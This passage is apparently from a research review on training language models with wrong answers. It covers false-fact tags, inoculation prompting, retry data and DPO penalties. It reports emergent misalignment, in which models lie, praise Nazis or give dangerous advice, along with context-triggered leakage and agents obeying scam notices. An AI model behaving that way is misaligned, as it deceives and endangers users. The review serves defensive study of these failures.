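The number of facts seems to matter more than the number of documents about each. In a separate experiment with 40 facts, the belief rate was 21% with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500. At 500 per fact, the model trained on about 20,000 documents, twice as many as the 100-fact model, which had 100 per fact. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test questions. In the experiment that varied the number of facts, more facts also meant more documents and longer training, so the effect could come from quantity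 rather than variety.

The 86% figure is for simple questions. The belief was weaker when a user pushed back, and weaker overall for false facts from two public datasets. Still, the model had learned a rule about the tag rather than a list of facts.

That doesn't show that a tag meaning "what follows is false" would keep a model from learning the claims after it as true. A model can follow a tag that states facts by copying from its prompt, but a "false" tag requires it to predict a false document without absorbing the content. Sutradhar and Roger included documents with true facts in the tag, because otherwise the tag could become a sign that the text was false. A developer who wanted the tag to signal falsehood would leave those documents out. Their training data also included ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

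Unlike training on ordinary synthetic documents, the tagged training also preserved most of the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones.

### Emergent misalignment from wrong answers

Fine-tuning on bad answers can make a model repeat their errors, but it can also change unrelated behaviour. Betley and colleagues showed this in a 2025 experiment, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned a model to answer programming requests with insecure code and not tell the user it was insecure. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users want. Such models scored only 47.4% on TruthfulQA, so the effect includes a loss of truthfulness.

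Training on bad medical, financial or sports advice can also cause emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some even with harmless answers, by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model detects signs of bad intent in the answers and shifts away from its usual helpful character.

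If this explanation is right, an innocent reason for the bad answers should prevent the spread. As a control in the original study, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which the assistant still wrote insecure code, but users had asked for it for educational purposes. They found no emergent misalignment in the resulting models.

### Inoculation prompting

In 2025, two groups turned this idea into a general method called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. Like the vaccine comparison by Raza and colleagues, the name refers to deliberate exposure, but here the protection comes from the instruction rather than from a correction.

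Tan and colleagues trained copies of a model on mathematics answers written in capitalised Spanish. Some copies trained with the instruction "You always respond in Spanish", and others with an instruction to use capitals. When tested with a neutral prompt, the copies trained with the Spanish instruction answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, and those trained with the capitals instruction answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. Each had mainly learned the habit that its instruction did not mention, although no training example showed that habit on its own.

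The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on answers that cheat at tasks, or on answers that express unpopular tastes. However, the models trained on insecure code still wrote it without the prompt, which described a bad character but didn't mention insecure code. By analogy, adding a general instruction to be dishonest when training on wrong answers might keep a model from becoming dishonest elsewhere, but the model might still give wrong answers without the instruction.

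Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a case closer to factual error. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems in which a user proposed a solution and the model praised it before working through the problem. The user was always right in training, so the model learned to agree even with wrong solutions. Stating in the training prompts that the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the same kind of problem. The wording mattered a great deal, since changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective.

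Both groups explain the method in much the same way as contextual shadowing: the instruction already makes the bad answer likely, so training has little left to change. Three findings support this:

- Meaningless strings and unrelated instructions gave little or no protection. An instruction about writing code that left out any mention of errors did not prevent emergent misalignment either.
- Tan and colleagues first taught a model to answer in German when its prompt read "You are Alice." That sentence then worked as an inoculation prompt for German, but had no such effect in a model without the earlier training.
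- In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also protected better against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

The method can therefore fail if a model refuses the request. *Believe It or Not* avoided this problem by asking the model to pretend. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to produce bad medical advice, probably because the model rejected harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt before choosing an instruction to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

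Wichers and colleagues report other limits. Preliminary experiments suggested that protection weakens with longer training, and two of six models became more willing to follow requests for the bad behaviour. But adding the prompts to data with no bad behaviour did not significantly reduce task performance, so a developer might not need to find every bad example first. Neither group tested whether inoculation reduces invented facts. Tan and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Chen and others in which similar prompting could, in principle, reduce hallucination.

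*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* combines this method with control tokens. An ordinary instruction can resemble the prompts that people later use, so the researchers invented a token that would never appear in them. Because a new token means nothing to a model, they first gave it a meaning by training the model on about 300 million tokens of documents. The documents described AI systems that behave badly in a special context named by the token and behave normally elsewhere. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the token in the prompt.

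A 120-billion-parameter model tested without the token gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same fine-tuning prompts but not the documents. On wider tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. But the benefit did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on the wider tests, without any extra documents.

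### Leakage when the tag is missing or ambiguous

All these methods rely on the model keeping the bad behaviour within one context. Some of it can still appear without the training prompt. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models very rarely gave misaligned answers under ordinary prompts, but that other prompts could bring the behaviour back. One was "You write secure code", which describes the opposite of what the models had learned to do.

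Dubiński and colleagues studied this systematically, starting with data that had no explicit tag. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, because the topic of fish had come to act as a tag. The model did as well on TruthfulQA as it had before this training, so a general test of truthfulness would not have revealed the problem.

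Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The model was then asked general questions, either with no system prompt or with one that told it to put its answer in a code template. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt, up to 90% insecure code in training | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| Code template, 20% insecure code in training | 22.3% | 31.2% |
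| Code template, 90% insecure code in training | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The ordinary conversations seemed to have solved the problem when the template was absent, but even a small share of bad data had a large effect when it was present. Models trained on 10,000 ordinary conversations after the insecure code, rather than on a mix of the two, also misbehaved when the prompt resembled code.

The educational control was less safe than it had seemed. When Dubiński and colleagues added cues from the training prompts to the test questions, GPT-4.1 showed significant misalignment. Inoculation prompts had a similar weakness. The original instruction brought the behaviour back, as expected, but so did harmless instructions of a similar form and instructions with the opposite meaning. This leakage was lower, but not zero, when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included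 reasoning.

A prompt's resemblance to the training instruction seems to matter more than its meaning in bringing back the bad behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares six kinds of prompt that do not ask for the behaviour, including negated instructions, prompts on neighbouring subjects and prompts that share keywords with the training instruction. For one version of inoculation prompting, the behaviour leaked most under prompts that merely shared the training instruction's structure. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts that revived the behaviour more strongly produced internal activity closer to that under the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted their effect better than textual similarity did.

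Leakage could be a particular problem for false answers, because a user's factual question can be identical to one in training. If the model learned to say "Sydney" when a tagged question asked for Australia's capital, a user who asks the same question provides everything but the tag. The tag then has to outweigh every other cue in the prompt. Insecure code and poisonous recipes, by contrast, come up in a small part of what people ask. Developers could test for leakage by asking the training questions without the tag and with a slightly altered tag, then comparing the answers with those of a model that never saw the errors.

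## Wrong steps followed by their correction

A tag works only while it is in the prompt. A developer can avoid depending on one by writing the right step directly after the wrong one, so that the model learns the error and its correction together. But the correction, which labels the step as wrong, then comes after the error, so training directly raises the probability of the wrong answer. When Ye and colleagues tested this method on synthetic arithmetic problems, models trained on solutions with many corrected mistakes solved more problems than models trained on flawless solutions, and they seldom made the mistakes themselves.

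### Arithmetic problems with errors inserted

The researchers needed errors that were certainly wrong and corrections that were certainly right. They did not trust a language model to write either, so they used a program that generates word problems in the style of a primary-school textbook. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. The program does all arithmetic modulo 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7. This keeps the numbers small, so that only the logic is difficult.

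Each sentence of a solution computes one quantity and starts by naming it. The most common mistake is to name a quantity before computing everything it depends on. To make retry data, a program takes a correct solution and, at the start of each sentence, inserts a wrong name with probability p, chosen at random from all the quantities that can't be computed yet. It adds a special token meaning "go back" after the wrong name, then draws again, so the probability of a second error in the same place is p². The correct step follows the last "go back" token.

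Ye and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on these problems. In the medium version, the training problems needed up to 15 operations and the hardest test problems needed 23. A program checked every step of 4,096 solutions per test, so reaching the right final number by luck did not count.

Inserted errors make solutions longer, so training on the same number of problems would mean training on more tokens. The researchers therefore kept the number of training tokens equal, so models trained with a higher error rate saw fewer problems. They also used a learning rate chosen for error-free data. Both decisions put the retry data at a disadvantage, but models trained on it were still more accurate. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are for the 23-operation problems, with the question placed before the facts.

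| Error rate p | All tests | All tests, errors masked | Hardest medium problems | Hardest medium problems, errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8 | – | 78.3 | – |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 94.5 | 93.2 |

Masking the errors, so that the model read them without learning to predict them, changed the overall average by at most 0.2 points. On the hardest problems, it raised accuracy by a few points in some cases and lowered it in others. At an error rate of 0.2, for example, masking lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 87.8% when the question came after the facts. Each figure is the best of two training runs and two ways of generating answers, so small differences mean little.

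### Why the models rarely repeat the errors

At error rate p, the training text contains on average

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

errors for every correct step. A 15-step solution would have 3.75 errors at a rate of 0.2, and 15 at a rate of 0.5. The trained models made far fewer. They went back less than 0.3 times per problem at a rate of 0.2, and 2 to 4 times at a rate of 0.5, where masking reduced the number.

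At an error rate of 0.2, the first attempt at each step in the training text is right with probability 0.8. If there is one right step and eight equally likely wrong ones, each wrong step has a probability of 0.025. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly and always writes the most probable continuation will therefore never write a wrong step.

Many systems instead sample at a chosen temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the right step in this example has probability

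0.8² / (0.8² + 8 × 0.025²) = 0.992

At a temperature of 1, the model would make an error in a fifth of its first attempts, just as the training text does.

Even when half of all attempts are wrong, a right step can still be more probable than any wrong one. Ye and colleagues give the example of two right steps and eight wrong ones, where each right step has probability 0.25 and each wrong step about 0.06.

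This stops working when the errors are concentrated. Let c be the share of errors that goes to the most common wrong step, and d the share of right continuations that goes to the most common right one. A model that always writes the most probable step will make the error if

p × c > (1 − p) × d

If there are two equally common right steps and only one wrong step, an error rate of 0.5 gives the wrong step a probability of 0.5 and each right step a probability of 0.25. The wrong step is then the most likely, so the model starts with it every time.

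Factual errors are often concentrated in this way. Most wrong answers about Australia's capital are probably "Sydney", so c is close to 1. There is only one right answer, so the model still gives it first as long as fewer than half of the training examples on that question begin with the error. But a dataset made up entirely of corrected mistakes has an error rate of 1, so it teaches the model to say "Sydney" first and "Canberra" second.

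Low error rates explain why the inserted mistakes did little harm, but the mistakes helped for other reasons. A model trained only on flawless solutions has never seen a mistake corrected, so it cannot recover after naming a quantity too early. Retry data includes these corrections, so a model trained on it can learn to recover. Each inserted error also gives the model an example of a quantity that cannot be computed yet, which flawless solutions never include.

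The researchers also tried errors that could be made without understanding the problem, by taking a name from a later sentence of the same solution. At an error rate of 0.1, average accuracy was 95.5%, slightly better than with the carefully built errors. At a rate of 0.5, it fell to 74.6%, well below the 91.8% for flawless data. The data sometimes marked a right step as wrong, because a quantity from a later sentence may already be computable. The errors were also concentrated near the end of a solution, where few later names remain. This concentration can't be the whole explanation, because masking the errors did not help (73.1%). Real collections of factual mistakes will also contain some true statements marked as false, which is a reason to keep the error rate low.

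### Noticing an error and fixing it

A model can show signs of an error without being able to correct it. Ye and colleagues took models trained only on flawless solutions and added a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity just after it names a quantity. The classifier predicted with 99% accuracy whether the quantity was ready to be computed. In sentences where a model had made an error, the classifier detected it about 60% of the time.

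They then used such classifiers while the model was solving problems. Whenever the classifier flagged a sentence as wrong, the system deleted it and the model randomly sampled a new one, up to ten times per solution. Accuracy on the hardest medium problems rose only from 78% to 80%, compared with about 95% after pretraining on retry data. A perfect detector would have helped much more, but the model has to find a different step to correct an error, and random retries draw on the same probabilities that produced the mistake.

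This difference affects how much training each skill needs. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune with less compute. It freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to some of the model's matrices. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 numbers, while a rank-4 addition to it is the product of a 768-by-4 matrix and a 4-by-768 matrix, which together have 6,144. Ye and colleagues took models that had seen only flawless solutions and fine-tuned them on retry data with an error rate of 0.2. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

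| Training | Errors in the loss | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless data only | 91.8 | – |
| Flawless data, then LoRA of rank 4 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| Flawless data, then LoRA of rank 32 | 90.5 | 92.3 |
| Flawless data, then LoRA of rank 256 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| Flawless data, then full fine-tuning | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Retry data from the start | 96.2 | 96.3 |

In this study, low-rank training on retry data never improved results by more than about a point. At low ranks it made them worse, though masking prevented most of the damage. This result best fits the concern that a model will learn the mistakes. Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining. The researchers concluded that developers should include corrections in pretraining rather than add them later.

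### A small fine-tune that did work

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, seems to contradict this advice. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. In the simplest test, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. The study defines a "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

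A value of 100% means that the model never corrects an error in its own reply, even though it can correct the same error when a user makes it. The average across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%.

Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 5,306 worked answers generated by reasoning models, which write long chains of thought and often change approach partway through. This reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Fewer than 2% of the answers were about mathematics, but two of the three tests were mathematical and the third was largely about numbers, so the model had learned a general habit of correction rather than facts about the test questions.

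| Test | Error in model's reply: before | After | Error in user's message: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% |
| School mathematics with inserted errors | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Mathematics with errors that models had made | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% |

The improvement is large, but the 76% figure overstates it slightly. On two of the tests, the model got worse at correcting users' errors, which also shrinks the blind spot. If it had corrected users' errors as well as before, the remaining blind spots on those tests would be 22% and 44% instead of 9% and 35%.

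The models in the arithmetic experiment had never been trained on corrections, so fine-tuning had to teach them the skill from scratch. Llama, by contrast, had been trained on a vast amount of human writing and could already correct most of the simple errors when they came from a user. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any further training, reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3% across the 14 models. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples probably made an existing skill easier to trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning datasets rarely do this, since more than half of the examples in the ones Tsui checked contained no words such as "Wait" or "However".

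The studies also used different measures. Ye and colleagues counted fully correct solutions to new problems. Tsui began each test with an error already in place, so the study does not show whether the fine-tuned model made fewer errors of its own or answered ordinary questions more accurately.

### Errors in the prompt and corrections in the loss

A developer can avoid teaching the model the error by putting it in the prompt and training only on the correction or critique that follows. This has the same effect on the loss as masking the error.

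An and colleagues used this design for mathematics and common-sense questions. They collected wrong solutions from several models and had GPT-4 identify the first wrong step, explain the error, and continue correctly from there. One wrong solution computed a film-maker's profit from DVD sales but forgot to subtract the $2,000 spent on making the film. The researchers kept only corrections that reached the right final answer, and judged 46 of a sample of 50 to be good or excellent. They then fine-tuned five models on a mix of these corrections and ordinary worked solutions. At test time, the models answered directly, without writing corrections.

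Adding the corrections improved every model on every task, by 0.3 to 4.6 percentage points. On a set of school mathematics problems, the largest model improved from 81.4% to 83.5%. The gain was still 1.4 points when both versions had the same number of training tokens, so longer training texts do not explain it. However, the researchers reported the best of many saved versions of each model, and differences this small are sensitive to such choices. A larger set of corrections helped low-rank fine-tuning only slightly, while full fine-tuning kept improving, much as in the arithmetic experiment.

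*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) compares imitating errors with reading them more cleanly. It uses 50,000 questions with unreliable answers from the web. GPT-4o judged about 44% of the answers to be wrong. One copy of each model learned to write these answers. Another copy read the same answers in its prompt and learned to write GPT-4o's critiques of them. Other copies trained on answers that GPT-4o had checked, or on GPT-4o's own answers. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics tests.

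| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Imitating the unreliable answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Imitating checked answers | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Critiquing the unreliable answers | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Qwen2.5-7B lost 17 points when it was trained to write the unreliable answers and gained 11 when it was trained to criticise the same answers. Learning from a stronger model does not fully explain the gain, because imitating GPT-4o's own answers worked less well. Having to work through the problem to find the fault probably helps. The critiques did not have to be perfect. About 20% of a sample of 50 contained mistakes, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averaged 52.0% when trained on critiques from a weaker model.

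The models in this study got better at answering, but they did not become reliable at criticising their own answers. When Wang, Yue and Chen let a model criticise and revise its answers, it did worse than when it answered directly, because it missed errors and rejected correct solutions. *Double-Checker* (2025) trains models for this kind of revision. Each training example contains a first answer and a critique of it, followed by a new solution if the answer was wrong. The critique confirms the answer if it was right. Without examples of right first answers, a model could learn that first answers are always wrong. *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?* (2024) also trains on correct and incorrect reasoning together, using mistakes made by Google's PaLM 2.

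### Training against false messages

The errors in these studies were mistakes in reasoning. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested the same design on false information from outside the model, such as a fake notice that a payment is due. The models had simulated tools for making payments, sending messages, submitting web forms and updating calendars, and a user asked them to do what the notice said.

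Again, models could recognise a falsehood and still fail to act on that recognition. In the main experiments, a model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. Across five models, the model still carried out the harmful action for between 27% and 99% of the notices it had rated 3 or lower.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models to refuse 249 false notices and carry out the actions requested in 249 genuine ones. They gave control models the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices. The tests used 203 genuine requests and 204 real attacks, including scam text messages and false claims from fact-checking archives.

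| Model and test | Harmful action: untrained | Control | Trained on false notices | Genuine requests completed: control | Trained on false notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

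This is some of the most direct support for the vaccine idea of Raza and colleagues. Unlike their rejection test, this test included genuine requests, so a model could not score well just by refusing everything. In the controls, training only on genuine notices, with the errors left out, made both models more likely to obey false ones.

The protection depended heavily on the rating question, which a real user would not ask. Without that question, the effect on Llama varied so much between three training runs that it may not be reliable. Training and testing also used the same set of tools, so a model might be less careful with unfamiliar tools.

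It is also unclear how much of this has to do with truth. Many scams have recognizable features, so a model can learn to refuse an urgent request for a password without knowing any facts. The researchers' false notices included 117 about schedules, places and procedures, such as a changed meeting point, and the models had no information showing that these were false. Before any defensive training, four of the five models obeyed 93% to 99% of them. The fifth, Gemini 3.6 Flash, refused every false request for credentials or money but obeyed 48% of the false logistics notices, even though it had rated their credibility at an average of only 1.7 out of 7.

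### Facts that no step can check

The arithmetic problems contain everything needed to find a mistake. If a solution names a quantity too early, the model can check the problem to find which numbers are missing. By contrast, nothing in the sentence "She was born on 3 March" shows that the date is wrong.

A model trained on "She was born on 3 March. No, she was born on 7 June" might learn the right date, although learning new facts in fine-tuning can have drawbacks. It might learn the wrong date. Or it might learn to retract birthdays in general, which helps only if it retracts wrong dates more often than right ones and has something better to replace them with.

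The effect of retractions on accuracy is easy to write down. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, s the probability that the model replaces a wrong first answer with the right one, and f the probability that it retracts a right answer and ends up wrong. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a) × s − a × f

Retry data raised accuracy on the hardest medium arithmetic problems by about 16 points out of a possible 22. If the share of right first attempts stayed about the same, s must have been high and f low. For facts, s seems to be much smaller. Tsui collected factual errors that two models had made and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. Qwen2.5 7B reached the right answer for 5.3% of its errors, and Llama 3.1 8B for 10.8%. If a model with s at 10.8% gives the right answer half the time, wrongly retracting 10.8% of its right answers would cancel the benefit.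 If it is right 90% of the time, wrongly retracting 1.2% would cancel it.

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) examined why models fail to recover from factual errors, using 111 answers in which a wrong fact had led to further claims. When asked for the fact on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases, so in nearly all of them the model had no right answer to return to. This is evidence against a common explanation, that the model could have given the right answer but became committed to a wrong one after writing its first few words. Replacing the wrong fact with the correct one did reduce the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%, as that explanation predicts, but replacing it with a different wrong fact worked about as well.

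These questions were about obscure facts, and the result would probably be different for well-known ones. Sadi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models defended a wrong answer with claims that the same models rejected when asked about them separately. A model that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital may also have learned that the country's parliament sits in Canberra, and it could check its answer against that fact. The common-sense questions used by An and colleagues may be closer to this case, and the corrections added 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points on those questions.

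Even a well-known fact is harder to recover once the error is in the text. Sadi and colleagues placed a false statement among true ones and asked models about it. When the text was long, models with the standard attention-based design repeated the falsehood in at least 93.5% of cases, counting only facts that both models in a matched pair could answer correctly without the text. The exception was the smallest model, which often could not read the statement at all. The researchers had told the models to answer only from the text, so much of this was following instructions, but it shows how strongly earlier words can affect the next ones.

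To find out whether retry data works for facts, researchers could build one dataset from facts that a model sometimes gets right and another from facts it never gets right. They would need to test the model on new questions of both kinds and record its first answers, its final answers, and how often it retracts something true.

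## Training that lowers the probability of wrong answers

Retry data trains a model to write an error and then correct it. Developers can instead mark the error in the loss, so that each training step makes the wrong answer less likely and the text needs no label. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the appeal with a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not state it as true in half of its answers.

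### Three kinds of penalty

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for giving probability to an unwanted token. If w is a wrong answer to a question q, the penalty is

− log(1 − p(w | q))

This is about 0.01 when the model gives w a probability of 0.01, and about 4.6 at a probability of 0.99. The full loss combines the penalty with the ordinary loss on the right answer r, and a number α sets its strength:

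loss = − log p(r | q) − α log(1 − p(w | q))

Developers often know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, therefore let the model supply a substitute. They take its most probable answers, leave out w, and draw one of the rest at random, with likelier answers drawn more often. The CRINGE loss then compares the two scores that the model gives these answers before it converts scores into probabilities. If s(w) is the score of the wrong answer and s(c) that of the substitute, the loss is

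log(1 + exp(s(w) − s(c)))

Adolphs and colleagues used the method to train chatbots to avoid toxic and contradictory replies. They then used a classifier to label the trained model's new replies as good or bad, and repeated the training with those replies added.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, is a widely used form of preference optimisation. It needs both a better and a worse answer, and it compares the model with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference:

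loss = − log σ( β [ log(p(r | q) / p_ref(r | q)) − log(p(w | q) / p_ref(w | q)) ] )

The expression in square brackets measures how much training has widened the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the reference. As the gap widens, the pair has less influence on training. Without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

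Suppose a model usually gets Australia's capital wrong. The table shows what one large training step on the three answers' scores would do under each method, with α and β set to 1. The starting numbers are invented, and the step changes each score independently.

| Training step | Canberra (right) | Sydney (penalised) | Melbourne (also wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
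| Unlikelihood penalty alone | 51.4% | 35.9% | 12.7% |
| Unlikelihood penalty and ordinary loss on Canberra | 76.8% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| CRINGE, with Canberra as the substitute | 58.9% | 31.0% | 10.1% |
| CRINGE, with Melbourne as the substitute | 38.0% | 32.2% | 29.8% |
| DPO, Canberra over Sydney | 51.6% | 38.0% | 10.4% |

The unlikelihood penalty on its own raises the other answers' scores in proportion to their probabilities, so Canberra's score rises three times as much as Melbourne's. CRINGE would select Canberra as the substitute three times out of four. The fourth time, it would select Melbourne, which is also wrong, and nearly triple its probability. DPO leaves Melbourne's score unchanged, so Melbourne's probability changes only slightly, as a result of changes in the other two scores.

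Penalizing a wrong answer gives a model little information about the right one. For example, a model might give one wrong birthday a probability of 50% and spread the rest evenly over the other 364 dates. Reducing the wrong date's probability to zero would then raise the right date's probability from 0.14% to only 0.27%. For facts like this, training has to supply the right answer or reward the model for abstaining.

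Penalising an answer that is already unlikely can make the right answer less likely too. DPO's loss pushes directly on log p(w), most strongly when the probability is low. If a step of the same size lowered log p for Melbourne alone, Melbourne would fall from 10% to 3%, but Sydney would rise from 60% to 71% and Canberra would fall from 30% to 26%. Most of the freed probability goes to the answer the model already prefers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces it to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model was already unlikely to give. The unlikelihood penalty pushes on an answer in proportion to the answer's probability, so its push on Melbourne would be a ninth as strong as DPO's.

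### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers during training, even though the loss falls. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, such as rewordings, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

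In the table above, a DPO step could not have made Canberra less likely because each score moved independently, but in a real model the scores are linked. The model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, h, and has another list of numbers for each token. To get a token's score, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. DPO pushes h in the direction of the right token's numbers minus the wrong token's numbers, which also raises the score of every other token whose numbers point that way.

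In an invented example with only two numbers per token, Canberra is (1, 3), Sydney is (0, 3) and Melbourne is (6, 0). Canberra minus Sydney is (1, 0). Moving h by 0.5 in that direction raises Canberra's score by 0.5, leaves Sydney's unchanged, and raises Melbourne's by 3. Starting from the same probabilities as before, Canberra falls from 30% to 16%, Sydney falls from 60% to 19%, and Melbourne rises from 10% to 65%. The DPO loss improves because Canberra goes from half as likely as Sydney to about four-fifths as likely, even though the model is now less likely to give the correct answer.

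Razin and colleagues showed that this happens even in very simple training. They first fine-tuned three models to respond to a statement with one word of agreement or disagreement, and then ran DPO on a single statement. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained most |
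|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah", and variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and variants of "sure" |

The size of the fall in probability is a poor guide to the harm. Llama's "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but only to other spellings of the same word. The dangerous cases were pairs of answers with similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never". Subtracting one from the other removes most of what makes "No" a negative answer, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

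The same thing happened with full answers. Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the pairs responsible, they added up the model's internal states over each answer, giving H⁺ for the preferred answer and H⁻ for the rejected one, and calculated

H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

A high value means that the model represents the answers similarly, even if their wording differs. Removing the pairs with high values prevented the loss of refusals better than adding the ordinary loss on the preferred answer did.

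Later work has tried to reduce displacement by changing the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a few tokens with collapsing probabilities cause much of the displacement, and reduces it by adding a regularisation term. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports severe displacement in a significant portion of 92,900 preferred answers after one pass of ordinary DPO, and milder displacement with a modified loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) tracks the probabilities of both answers and reworded versions of them to detect displacement. A test for hallucination would also need to track other wrong answers, such as Melbourne.

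The effect of one step may not last through a whole training run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) went back through earlier versions of a fully trained model and used gradients to estimate whether the penalties at each stage were moving it towards or away from its final answers. When training consisted only of penalties, the penalties consistently pushed the model towards those answers, as the squeezing effect would suggest.

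In DPO, the preferred answers had most of the influence on the model's answers to new prompts similar to those in training. On prompts from a different dataset, the penalties made the final answers less likely early in training but more likely later. Removing the penalties early on still made the model's answers worse, so their early effect seems to have been a useful restraint. Penalties may therefore matter most for questions unlike those in the training data, where a developer has the least control over what replaces the penalised answer. The tests covered helpfulness, reasoning and tool use, but not factual accuracy.

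### Near misses

Hamdan and Yuret, who subtracted the log-probabilities of a model trained on wrong answers, found that doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 raised accuracy on school science questions by nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of right answers in ordinary fine-tuning raised it by less than one point on average. The advantage was limited to the range between roughly 64 and 256 training examples, after which accuracy leveled off.

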